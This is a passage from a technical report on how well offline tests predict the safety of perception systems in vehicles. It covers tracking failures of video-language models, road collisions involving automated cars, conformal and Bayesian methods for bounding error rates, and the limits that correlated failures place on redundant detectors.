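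An analysis of Gemini's written reasoning supports this. More than half of the failures came from misidentifying an event, such as which two cups had moved. Others came from confusing similar objects. In a volleyball clip where everyone wore the same uniform, the model recognised each touch of the ball but kept giving the same player a different shirt number. A smaller group came from failing to update the result. For example, the model recognised that the centre cup had moved but still placed the object under the centre cup. A model's written reasoning may not reflect exactly how it reached its answer, but the three kinds of error resemble failures to detect an object, match it and update its track.

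Al-Ratrout and colleagues tested models on longer videos by asking in what order a television character wore different outfits. Two models scored 37 to 38 per cent, when guessing would give 20. To check whether models were following the named character, the researchers changed the name in the question but kept the video and answer options the same. Three open models, tested on three series, changed their answers in only 4 to 31 per cent of cases. The correct answer for the new character was not always among the options, so the test shows only whether a model reacts to the name. But characters usually wear different clothes, so a model that was following the named character should have changed its answer much more often.

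The models reacted more often when the new character had a different gender, which suggests that they used gender as a rough cue. When the researchers removed the answer options and asked for a written reply, the open models got none of 151 answers completely right.

The open models saw only 16 frames per episode, or one every 73 seconds in the series with the shortest episodes, which is too few to follow a person continuously. Choosing frames from the moments when characters changed clothes raised two models' scores by about 20 percentage points on the series with the longest episodes, but did not help on the one with the shortest. Doubling the number of frames did not improve character tracking. Sparse frames explain some of the wrong answers, but not why the models ignored the name.

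### What this implies for dedicated trackers

A video-language model's failure to count the rolls of a die, or to follow an actor through 16 frames, cannot be used to estimate how often a dedicated traffic tracker will fail. Authorities do not currently certify video-language models for detecting traffic. A dedicated tracker processes many frames per second, stores an explicit position and velocity for each object, and may also use radar or lidar to measure distance.

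Some of the causes could still affect dedicated trackers too. Similar objects are hard for any software to tell apart, and no tracker can observe a hidden object. The name-change experiment also shows that a model can score better than chance without doing the task the score is meant to measure. A dedicated tracker could similarly do well on recordings in which objects rarely meet, because it would only need to match each box to the nearest track.

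Sun and colleagues created the DanceTrack dataset in 2022 from videos of groups of dancers who wear similar clothes and often change places. ByteTrack, a widely used dedicated tracker, detected the dancers well but could not keep them apart. Its MOTA was 89.6 per cent, but its HOTA was only 47.7 per cent, and the identity part of its HOTA score was 32.1 per cent. On MOT17, a standard collection of street scenes, its HOTA was 63.1 per cent.

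Newer trackers have narrowed this gap. *Multiple Object Tracking as ID Prediction* (Gao, Qi and Wang, 2025) describes a tracker that learns the matching step instead of following fixed rules. The tracker reaches a HOTA of about 70 per cent and an identity score of about 60 per cent on DanceTrack. QTrack's 30 per cent HOTA came from only four excerpts of the same dataset, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests dedicated trackers are well ahead on this task. An identity score of 60 per cent still leaves many errors, and neither score shows how the tracker would perform on ships or aircraft.

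The standard tracking datasets are also small when counted by video. *Generative Semantic Multi-Object Tracking* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 videos in MOT17, 8 in MOT20 and 100 in DanceTrack. MOT20 contains about 3,800 tracks, but if each video counts as one test, a tracker that made no serious errors in all eight would still have an upper confidence bound of 31 per cent on the proportion of videos with a serious error.

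Scoring rules may ignore tracking errors. Liao and colleagues test models that both track objects and describe them in words. When a tracker splits one object into several tracks, their description score counts only the best description, and it leaves out objects that the tracker missed. A model could therefore miss nine objects out of ten and still get a perfect description score by describing the tenth correctly. This is reasonable for judging descriptions, because separate scores cover the tracking.

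Tests on vehicle recordings are closer to the intended use, but they are also often short. Scenes in nuScenes last 20 seconds, and Poh and colleagues' results suggest that tracking scores on them may also depend on how familiar the places are. AirTrack's encounter score required only three seconds of steady tracking, which is a sensible minimum for raising an alarm but does not test whether the system recognises an aircraft that disappears behind a cloud and returns a minute later.

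Encounters at sea can last much longer. Two ships that approach each other at a combined 20 knots take 18 minutes to cover six nautical miles. A 20-second clip would show less than 2 per cent of that encounter, and might miss every moment when waves, glare or another ship hides the target. A test of long-term tracking has to include the whole approach, with the target hidden as often and for as long as it would be in operation.

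### Failures on public roads

Official records describe several collisions in which an automated car had detected the other road user but misjudged its motion. The most detailed record is the 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on a collision in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

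The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 metres ahead. The system then repeatedly changed how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
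| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the woman, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore treated her as stationary until it had built up a new history, although she had been walking steadily across the road. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

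By the time the system predicted that she would be in the car's lane, it could no longer steer around her. It then held back its response for one second, a delay that Uber had added to prevent unnecessary emergency braking. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of operators. It did not treat the tracking failure as the main cause, but the sequence shows how a good detection score could have hidden a dangerous tracker. The system had an object in roughly the right place for several seconds, so a frame-by-frame test that ignored object type might have counted few misses. Tracking scores such as MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA might not have revealed the problem either, because they are calculated from boxes and identity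 numbers and do not measure whether the software uses the motion history behind them.

A different kind of error led to a collision in San Francisco in March 2023, when a car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus at about 10 miles per hour. According to Cruise, the car had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the hidden front section and braked too late when the rear section slowed. A tracker could have kept the correct identity for the bus throughout and still made this error, because the two sections of an articulated bus can move differently. Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles.

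In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a truck was towing backwards. The pickup was angled across the centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo said that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup wasn't facing the way it was moving. In February 2024, Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles. The second collision shows that cars running the same software can repeat the same mistake, so they are not independent checks on each other.

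Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, reported another prediction error in 2025. In April, a car approached one of its robotaxis from the side in Las Vegas and stopped at the edge of the road. Here, too, the robotaxi had detected the other car, but it wrongly predicted that the car would pull into its lane and braked hard too late to avoid a collision. Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles.

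The evidence for these explanations varies. The NTSB investigated the Uber collision, whereas the accounts of the other three come from the companies' own recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. Such records seldom state which offline tests the software had passed, so readers cannot tell whether the tests lacked people pushing bicycles, articulated buses and backward-facing pickups, or included them but were scored in a way that did not reveal the errors.

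## Does a good offline score predict safe behaviour?

A detector with a good offline score can still guide a vehicle badly. Its few errors may be the dangerous ones, and on a moving vehicle an error also changes what the camera records next.

### Same miss rate, different consequences

Suppose a test set for a car contains 900 parked cars about 100 metres ahead and 100 pedestrians crossing 25 metres ahead. One detector misses ten of the parked cars, and another misses ten of the pedestrians. Both detectors miss 1 per cent of the objects.

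The first detector will probably find each parked car a second or two later, when there is still plenty of room. There is far less time to detect the pedestrians. A car travelling at 50 km/h that starts braking half a second after a detection, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 21 metres, short of a pedestrian 25 metres ahead. If the detection comes half a second late, the car needs 28 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

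A consequence-weighted metric gives each object a weight $w_i$ for how much harm a miss could do:

$$\text{weighted miss rate} = \frac{\sum_{\text{missed}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_i}$$

With a weight of 1 for a pedestrian and 0.01 for a distant parked car, the first detector scores 0.09 per cent and the second 9.2 per cent.

The weights are hard to choose. The same late detection does no harm at 30 km/h, because the car stops in about 13 metres. The right weight therefore depends on the speed, the brakes and the planner, and a new planner may need new weights. Kaul and colleagues' criticality metrics cover some of these factors, but weights worked out on a recording apply only to the path the recording vehicle took.

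### Errors that change the next image

Suppose a car steers by camera, and a small error pushes it 0.1 metres to the right every second. Suppose also that each second the car corrects a share $c$ of its distance $d$ from the lane centre. Then

$$d_{t+1} = (1-c)\,d_t + 0.1$$

If $c$ is 0.5, the car settles 0.2 metres from the centre. If the model does not detect that the car is off-centre, $c$ is 0, and the car is a metre from the centre after ten seconds and keeps drifting.

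An offline test can measure the 0.1 but gives little information about $c$, because a careful human driver made the recording and nearly every image shows the road from the middle of the lane. Two models can therefore have the same offline error even though only one of them can stay on the road.

Feedback can also make an error less serious. If a detector misses a distant pedestrian, the car keeps approaching, and the pedestrian appears larger in the image and becomes easier to detect. Whether the detector finds the pedestrian soon enough to avoid a collision depends on the whole vehicle.

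### Steering networks tested both ways

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compared offline tests with driving in an urban simulator, using a varied set of trained models. Offline accuracy correlated only weakly with driving quality, and a network with very low prediction error could drive catastrophically. Other offline metrics correlated with driving quality more than 60 per cent better than mean squared error did, but that improvement started from a weak correlation. If a correlation rose from 0.3 to 0.48, for example, the metric would still explain less than a quarter of the variation in driving quality.

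In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues looked at individual driving scenarios instead. They extended the work in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), which tests three public networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. Each network computes a steering angle from front-camera images. Their developers built them for a competition run by the education company Udacity. The competition's data consist of a training video of 33,808 images and a test video of 5,614.

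The researchers created 90 scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. In the offline test, the simulated car followed the road correctly regardless of the network's output, and the network passed if its steering error averaged less than 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car and failed if the car strayed about one metre or more from the lane centre. A car 1.5 metres from the centre had left its lane.

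| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Passed offline, failed in the closed loop | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Failed offline, passed in the closed loop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |
| Share of scenarios where the tests disagreed | 46% | 63% | 60% |

In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree in every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre because the small errors added up.

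Across the three networks, 150 of the 194 runs that passed offline (77 per cent) failed in the closed loop. The failure rate over all 270 runs was 83 per cent, so an offline pass made a failure only slightly less likely. An offline failure was more informative, since 74 of the 76 runs that failed offline also failed in the closed loop. The other two are exceptions to the statement by Ul Haq and colleagues, in their abstract, that large offline errors "always" led to severe violations. Both were close to the limits, and the researchers think those cars would have failed on a longer road.

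The offline limit may have been too generous. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5 degrees because a car heading that far off course at 30 km/h ends up about a metre to the side after 2.7 seconds. But a steering error makes a car turn continuously. If the angles refer to the front wheels, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres would end up about four metres to the side in the same time. A stricter limit would have caught more failures. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the 2.5-degree limit changed the counts but not their conclusion. The rank correlation between steering error and distance from the lane centre, which doesn't depend on any limit, was below 0.5 for all three networks.

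They also searched for conditions under which the offline test would be enough, using more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. No rule was more than 71 per cent accurate at predicting when the offline and simulator tests would agree, and the rules differed between networks. A developer could still use a large offline error to reject a network early, but a network that passed offline would still need testing in the simulator.

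These percentages do not apply to detectors and trackers. The three networks steered the car directly, so every error reached the wheels. A detector's output goes through a tracker and a planner, which may smooth out a brief error or make a persistent one worse.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) revisits the question because earlier work had rarely gone beyond simple settings. It proposes an offline metric for driving models that doesn't need high-quality perception data or predictions of other road users' behaviour, which would make it easy to run on large collections of recordings. For detectors, the length of detection gaps may be a more useful offline measure than the detection rate, as it was in simulations by Piazzoni's group.

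### How closely does the simulator match the road?

A closed-loop test in a simulator is only as reliable as the simulated images and vehicle. To check the images, Ul Haq and colleagues generated 100 sunny scenarios and matched 92 of them to stretches of the real test video with similar steering. They then compared each network's error on the real and simulated images.

The average difference was 0.7 degrees for Autumn, 0.6 for Komanda and 2.0 for Chauffeur. The researchers accepted differences of up to 2.5 degrees and concluded that simulated data were a reliable substitute. But 2.5 degrees is also the offline pass limit, so a network could pass on real images and fail on simulated ones while staying within the accepted difference. The differences are also large compared with the networks' average errors on the real video, about 0.9 degrees for Autumn, 1.0 for Komanda and 1.4 for Chauffeur.

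In about a third of Chauffeur's pairs, the difference exceeded even the 2.5 degrees, always because the network did worse on the simulated images. Here the simulator made the network look less safe than it was. Another simulator could make it look safer, for example by drawing fog that is easier to see through than real fog. The comparison cannot rule this out, because it covered only sunny weather, while the 90 closed-loop scenarios also included rain, snow and fog.

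The simulator was good enough to show that small steering errors can accumulate. Before it could be used to estimate how often a real car would leave its lane, it would have to match real conditions much more closely, in every kind of weather, and testers would have to check that the simulated car responds to steering like the real one.

### Bounding the error with conformal prediction

Engineers can also use test data to bound the perception error, rather than rely on the average score, and then calculate whether the vehicle stays safe for every error within that bound. In the steering example, suppose that each second a known controller corrects half the offset and perception errors add at most 0.1 metres. A car that starts in the centre will then never be more than 0.2 metres away from it, whatever the individual errors are.

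Conformal prediction is a way to obtain such a bound without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. An engineer records $N$ runs, notes the largest perception error in each, and sorts these values from smallest to largest. The runs have to be exchangeable with the next one, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next run's largest error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. To cover it with probability $1-\alpha$, the engineer takes the value at rank

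$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,500 runs and $\alpha$ of 5 per cent, this is the 1,426th smallest value.

The 95 per cent is the probability that one future run stays within the bound, averaged over the calibration samples the engineer might have drawn. This guarantee is weaker than an upper confidence bound on a failure rate. Conformal prediction needs 999 runs to give a bound that holds with 99.9 per cent probability, but it takes 2,995 runs to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 fails.

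Using the largest error in each run also deals with dependence between frames. But a single bound for the whole run can be far too loose if perception is usually accurate and occasionally poor. Setting a separate bound for each step means dividing the 5 per cent among all the steps. For a run of 90 steps, finite bounds would then require at least 1,799 calibration runs.

### State-dependent bounds, step by step

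Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, start from the observation that perception error often depends more on where the vehicle is, or how fast it is moving, than on how much time has passed. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the complete system many times, recording its true state and what the perception model reports.
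2. Divide the possible states into regions, such as a straight corridor and the area near a corner. A search algorithm places the boundaries to keep the bounds tight, especially in regions the vehicle visits often and early in a run.
3. Use separate runs to calculate a conformal bound for each region from the largest error in each run while the vehicle was there. The error probabilities for all regions add up to 5 per cent.
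4. Start with all permitted starting states and calculate every state the vehicle could reach one step later, given the controller, the equations of motion and any perception error within the bounds. Repeat this for each later step. This is reachability analysis.
5. Check whether any of these sets contains an unsafe state. If none does, the vehicle stays safe with at least 95 per cent probability.

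Geng and colleagues first applied it to Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images. The researchers used 500 simulated runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to test them.

With seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets over 90 steps totalled 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best method that varied its bounds by time. The new bounds held throughout 95.2 per cent of test runs. The calculation took 256 hours instead of 48, and with two regions the result was worse than the older method's.

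The other experiment used a one-tenth-scale racing car that relied on lidar to turn a corner. With nine regions, the analysis guaranteed that the car would stay at least 20.95 centimetres from the wall, compared with 19.99 centimetres for the best time-based result. The total area of the reachable sets was only about 0.5 per cent smaller than the best time-based total. Analysing five seconds of driving took 212 hours.

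Geng and colleagues collected every calibration run in closed loop with the same controller that they later verified, because a different controller would take the vehicle through different states. A recording of a human driver would not meet this condition. Changing the controller would require new calibration runs even if the perception model stayed the same.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract states which outputs are acceptable in each situation. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a set of permitted outputs $M(x)$ for every true state $x$, with two conditions:

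$$h(x,e) \in M(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f\big(x, g(y)\big) \in R \;\text{ for every } y \in M(x)$$

The first condition, conformance, requires the output of the perception model $h$ to stay within the permitted set in every environment $e$ that the contract covers. The second, correctness, requires the controller $g$ and the vehicle's motion $f$ to keep the vehicle within a set of safe states $R$ for any permitted output.

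For example, if the car ahead is 40 metres away, a contract might permit estimates from 35 to 42 metres. Engineers test whether the model's estimates stay in that range and separately prove that the controller keeps a safe distance whenever they do. At 200 metres, the contract could permit much larger errors. The contract therefore accounts for some errors being more dangerous than others, without anyone choosing weights. The proof also covers how errors affect the model's later inputs.

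Miao and colleagues use the idea in reverse. While the car is driving, a neural network takes the perception output and estimates a set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these, such as the one with the shortest distance to the car ahead.

They tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a car that kept to its lane while following another vehicle. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the learned models. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased journey times by an average of 2.8 per cent.

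In the remaining 12, the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set, so conformance had failed. On held-out data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The safety theorem holds only if the set always contains the true state, which no finite test can prove. The researchers chose five kinds of extreme weather, so the 73 per cent recovery rate is not an estimate of performance on the road.

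### Does the guarantee still hold somewhere new?

A bound calibrated in one environment may fail in another because of distribution shift. The Mountain Car experiment with blurred images did not test this, since the calibration and test runs had the same blur. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address the problem by calculating the probability that the original model of perception still applies.

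One method divides the possible states into small tiles and counts how often the perception model gives each estimate in each tile. These counts give a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest chance of success consistent with those intervals. When data arrive from a new environment, the method calculates how likely it is that the true probabilities there still fall within the original intervals. The result might be 70 per cent confidence that the chance of success is at least 58 per cent.

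In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a point using noisy estimates of its position. Model checking gave a lower bound of 58 per cent on its chance of success, and the agent succeeded in every run. The confidence that the model still applied was 65 to 78 per cent for four new datasets from the same environment. This confidence fell to zero for each of ten environments with a large added bias, where the agent's success rate was between 3 and 51 per cent.

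The separation is clear, but Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not tell whether those environments were inside or outside the original model. A developer with 1,000 runs from a new environment would notice without this method that the success rate had halved. Smaller changes are harder to detect, and the experiment does not show how the method handles them.

The reported confidence is also the median over all tiles, so the confidence may be lower for up to half of them. The paper's theorem applies to a more conservative measure. The whole model applies only if every tile the vehicle might visit matches. If each of 100 tiles had an independent 99 per cent chance of matching, the chance that all of them matched would be only 37 per cent.

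Peper and colleagues also verified a version of Mountain Car and guaranteed at least a 99.9 per cent chance of reaching the goal from two starting states. In both, the car was already high on the hill and moving fast, roughly three or four steps from the goal. Geng and colleagues started their car at rest at the bottom, which is much harder to analyse.

### What the guarantees assume

The methods differ in how they treat errors that persist from one frame to the next. The bounds of Geng and colleagues allow for such errors because each run counts as one sample. Peper and colleagues assume that the environment affects each image independently, so their method greatly underestimates the chance of a long series of errors in real haze. Their experiments added fresh random noise at every step, so they could not reveal this problem.

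Both methods still need calibration runs that represent future operation. A 5 per cent chance of exceeding the bounds is high for a safety case, although exceeding them does not necessarily cause a crash. Lowering that chance to 1 in 1,000 with seven regions of equal weight would take at least 6,999 calibration runs.

The proofs also assume that the equations of motion are correct. The racing car's equations assume that its tyres never slip. If they do, the car can leave the calculated reachable sets even when every perception error is within its bound. Engineers could add a margin for errors in the equations, but they would need evidence for its size, and the reachable sets would grow.

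Traffic makes the calculation much harder because each additional ship or car adds its own position and velocity. The Mountain Car and the racing car had no other vehicles to avoid, and the CARLA scenarios had one vehicle ahead. Peper and colleagues needed 576 tiles for a system with two variables, each divided into 24 intervals. Seven variables at the same resolution would need about 4.6 billion tiles. They suggest using smaller tiles only where necessary, which would reduce the number of tiles but not the number of variables.

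For detectors, the greatest difficulty is an object the model misses. The conformal methods above bound errors in a quantity such as distance or position, but a missed pedestrian has no estimated distance. An engineer could count a miss as an infinite error. With 1,500 runs, a 95 per cent bound is then finite only if at most 74 runs contain a miss. At 99.9 per cent, a single miss makes the bound infinite.

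## What can other evidence add to a sampled test?

About 3,000 independent, representative encounters without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, and supporting a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many encounters. Developers can reduce the number needed by using evidence from outside the test. Each reduction depends on an assumption, though, and supporting that assumption can take as much data as the original test.

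### What the developer knew beforehand

A sensor that passes a test can have a less than 95 per cent chance of meeting its safety target, and Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) calculate how much less in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*. Suppose that 20 of every 100 sensors tested meet the target. If half of those 20 pass, and 5 per cent of the other 80 also pass, then 14 sensors pass and four of them (29 per cent) do not meet the target.

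Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which gives each possible failure rate a weight before the test. It then multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed result at that rate. If developers have good reason to expect a reliable detector, they need fewer tests to confirm it.

The choice of prior can greatly change how much testing is required, even when the prior is meant to express ignorance. For a target of one error in 10 million hours, the usual failure-free test takes 30 million hours. Berk and colleagues reduce this to 19.2 million hours solely by using Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice when nothing is known in advance.

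*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference as a way to use prior knowledge without having to justify a full probability distribution. The developer states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. Strigini, Zhao and others applied it to road tests of autonomous vehicles in 2019.

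Suppose the claim is a miss rate of no more than 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90 per cent at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 1,000, where an inadequate detector has its best chance of passing. After $n$ encounters without a miss, the probability that the claim is true is at least

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n}{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n + 0.1\,(1-0.001)^n}$$

This reaches 95 per cent confidence after 830 encounters, compared with 2,995 for the ordinary test. It takes 1,731 if the developer starts with 80 per cent confidence, and 3,270 if the developer starts with 50 per cent. The last figure is higher than the ordinary test's because the result is a stronger statement, giving the probability that this detector meets the claim.

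In the worst case, a single miss leaves no confidence in the claim, because the developer's statement also fits a prior under which the detector is either perfect or inadequate, and the miss rules out perfection. The developer therefore has to add a lower limit on the miss rate, for example that no detector of this kind misses fewer than 1 aircraft in 100,000. With that limit, a test with one miss needs about 5,400 encounters, compared with 4,740 under the ordinary formula.

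The main difficulty is justifying the 90 per cent. Eight earlier detectors from the same development process would be enough under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records, if all eight had met the limit of 1 in 10,000. But showing that even one detector meets it takes about 30,000 failure-free encounters. Zhao and colleagues say that finding suitable priors for autonomous vehicles remains an open problem and depends on the case.

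### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Most encounters are easy, so a random test spends most of its effort on cases that the detector will almost certainly get right. Importance sampling deliberately includes more of the difficult ones and corrects for this afterwards. If $p(x)$ is how often a kind of encounter occurs in operation and $q(x)$ is how often it occurs in the test, the estimated miss rate is

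$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{missed}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose 1 per cent of aircraft appear in front of a low sun, and a detector misses 10 per cent of these and 1 in 100,000 of the others. Its overall miss rate is then about 0.1 per cent. Estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 99,000 random encounters, but only about 3,800 if half the test encounters have a low sun. To correct for the changed mix, the estimate counts each miss in low sun as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a miss and each miss elsewhere as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

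The correction depends on knowing how often low sun occurs. If it occurs in 2 per cent of encounters instead of the assumed 1 per cent, the true miss rate is almost twice the estimate.

The test also provides little evidence about the easy encounters. It contains about 1,900 of them, and with no misses the 95 per cent upper bound on their miss rate is 0.16 per cent, which is higher than the estimated rate for all encounters. That estimate is accurate only because the example assumes that misses in easy encounters are extremely rare. A developer who doesn't know whether they are that rare has to test large numbers of easy encounters too.

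In scenario-based testing of vehicles, engineers divide operation into types of scenario, such as a car cutting in ahead, and test selected examples of each. Zhao and colleagues weight each type by how often it occurs, as in stratified sampling, but the examples within a type also need weights. Developers often use a search algorithm to find the most difficult examples, and they cannot calculate those weights unless they know how likely the algorithm was to choose each one.

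### When can scenario testing stop?

Many developers stop testing once they have covered a planned set of conditions. Zhao and colleagues object that even full coverage leaves the residual risk (the probability of failure that remains in operation) unknown. Finding and fixing many faults does not establish that risk either. In a study of large IBM software systems, more than 60 per cent of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Removing hundreds of these could improve safety less than removing one fault that often causes failures.

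They therefore compare scenario tests with random driving by the risk that remains after repair. In the simplest version of their model, a vehicle has one fault, which causes a failure in a share $q$ of random scenarios. Once a test exposes the fault, engineers remove it completely. The expected failure rate after $t$ random scenarios is

$$q(1-q)^t$$

With scenario testing, $t_i$ tests of type $i$ each expose the fault with probability $d_i$, and the expected rate is

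$$q\prod_i (1-d_i)^{t_i}$$

Suppose there are 100 types of scenario and 10,000 tests, and a fault causes a failure in 1 per cent of scenarios of one type. The developer can divide the tests equally among the types or draw them at random from the scenarios met in operation.

| How often the faulty type occurs in operation | Chance that the fault survives random testing | Chance that it survives equal testing of every type |
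|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of scenarios | 90% | 37% |
| 1% of scenarios | 37% | 37% |
| 10% of scenarios | Less than 0.01% | 37% |

Equal testing is better than random testing at finding faults in rare situations but worse at finding them in common ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better and that when to stop testing should depend on how much residual risk the assessor will accept. Their model is less realistic for a learned detector because it assumes that a repair removes the fault without adding new ones, which retraining cannot guarantee.

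### How far a simulator can replace real tests

Developers run most dangerous scenarios in simulation, so the failure rate they measure may differ from the real one. Zhao and colleagues propose a check called risk estimation fidelity. The simulator passes if the failure rates estimated from simulated and real tests differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, with a chosen probability.

In the paper's invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The simulator passes if there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the real and simulated rates differ by no more than two percentage points. The probability is 83 per cent at first, and doubling the number of simulated tests raises it to 91 per cent. The simulator passes only after the engineers improve it and its near-miss rate rises to 2.9 per cent.

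The developer then runs 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator, which give a simulated near-miss rate of between 2.7 and 3.0 per cent. To apply the result to real roads, Zhao and colleagues widen the range by the tolerance on each side, to between 0.7 and 5.0 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. But the original 500 real scenarios had already given a narrower range of 1.8 to 5.0 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, so the extra simulation did not improve on them. Zhao and colleagues suggest a smaller tolerance or more simulated data, but more simulation alone can't narrow the range much, because the tolerance makes up most of its width.

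Confirming a smaller tolerance takes more real tests. For a detector that misses 1 aircraft in 1,000, a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points is half the miss rate. Confirming it would take about 15,000 real encounters, even with unlimited simulated tests and a simulator that matched reality perfectly. That is five times as many as a failure-free test of the claim would need.

Failure rates in simulation and on the road could also match even when the failures themselves differ. If the simulator made fog too easy and glare too hard, the two errors might cancel out. Zhao and colleagues recognise this, and they consider a hazard missing from the simulation much worse than a simulated failure that would never happen on the road. A simulator is still useful for finding weaknesses, since engineers can check each failure it reveals against real recordings.

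### Adding a second detector

Suppose a vehicle reacts if either of two detectors finds an object, and each detector misses 1 encounter in 1,000. As with the two cameras described earlier, if the second detector misses 10 per cent of the encounters that the first misses, both fail together once in 10,000 encounters. The rate would be once in a million if their misses were independent.

Only the first detector's misses provide evidence about that 10 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the share is lower requires at least 29 such misses, with the second detector finding the object every time, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. The first detector takes about 29,000 encounters to produce 29 misses. Testing the pair directly against a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 encounters, so studying the overlap saves almost no testing.

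Staged encounters can produce misses faster. If the first detector misses 10 per cent of aircraft in low sun, 290 staged encounters in those conditions give about 29 misses. The result applies only to low sun, and the two detectors might fail together more often in haze.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, examine the same problem for automated driving and first estimate how many images a direct test would need. German traffic had about one death per 250 million kilometres in 2019. They assume one labelled image every ten metres over that distance, then multiply the number of images by three for 95 per cent confidence, by ten because people may expect automated cars to be ten times safer, and by two because perception may cause only half of the permitted deaths. This gives 1.5 trillion images, or 23,000 trillion under less favourable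 assumptions.

Labelling the smaller number of images would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year, if each image took five minutes and labellers earned the German minimum wage. This assumes that people label every image, including those of empty road. Gottschalk and colleagues insist on including those because fatal crashes have begun in situations that looked harmless to people.

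Two independent detectors would reduce the 1.5 trillion images to 52 million. To allow for dependence, let $p$ be each detector's failure rate and $\rho$ the correlation between their failures. When failures are rare, the probability that both fail is approximately

$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

The first term soon dominates. With a correlation of only 0.01, the test needs 36.9 billion images, about 700 times as many as with independent failures. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as the direct test.

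Their experiments suggest that the errors of separately trained networks are far from independent. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects and measured the correlation between each pair's errors.

| What differed between the two networks | Letters | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random course of training | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Network design and starting weights | 0.71 | 0.74 |
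| Training images, network design and starting weights | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Changing the networks' design made almost no difference, but using separate training images helped somewhat. Training the networks to make different mistakes lowered the correlation for letters to below 0.3, but also reduced their average accuracy from 91 to about 72 per cent. Networks given views of three-dimensional digits from different angles had a correlation of about 0.25. If that correlation held for two detectors that each miss 1 object in 1,000, they would both miss the same object about once in 4,000 encounters.

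These were easy classification tasks with high error rates, so the correlations cannot be applied directly to a camera and a radar. Radar works in darkness and is much less affected by fog, which should make joint failures less common. Some objects are still hard for both to detect, such as a small wooden boat that reflects little radar energy and has the sun behind it.

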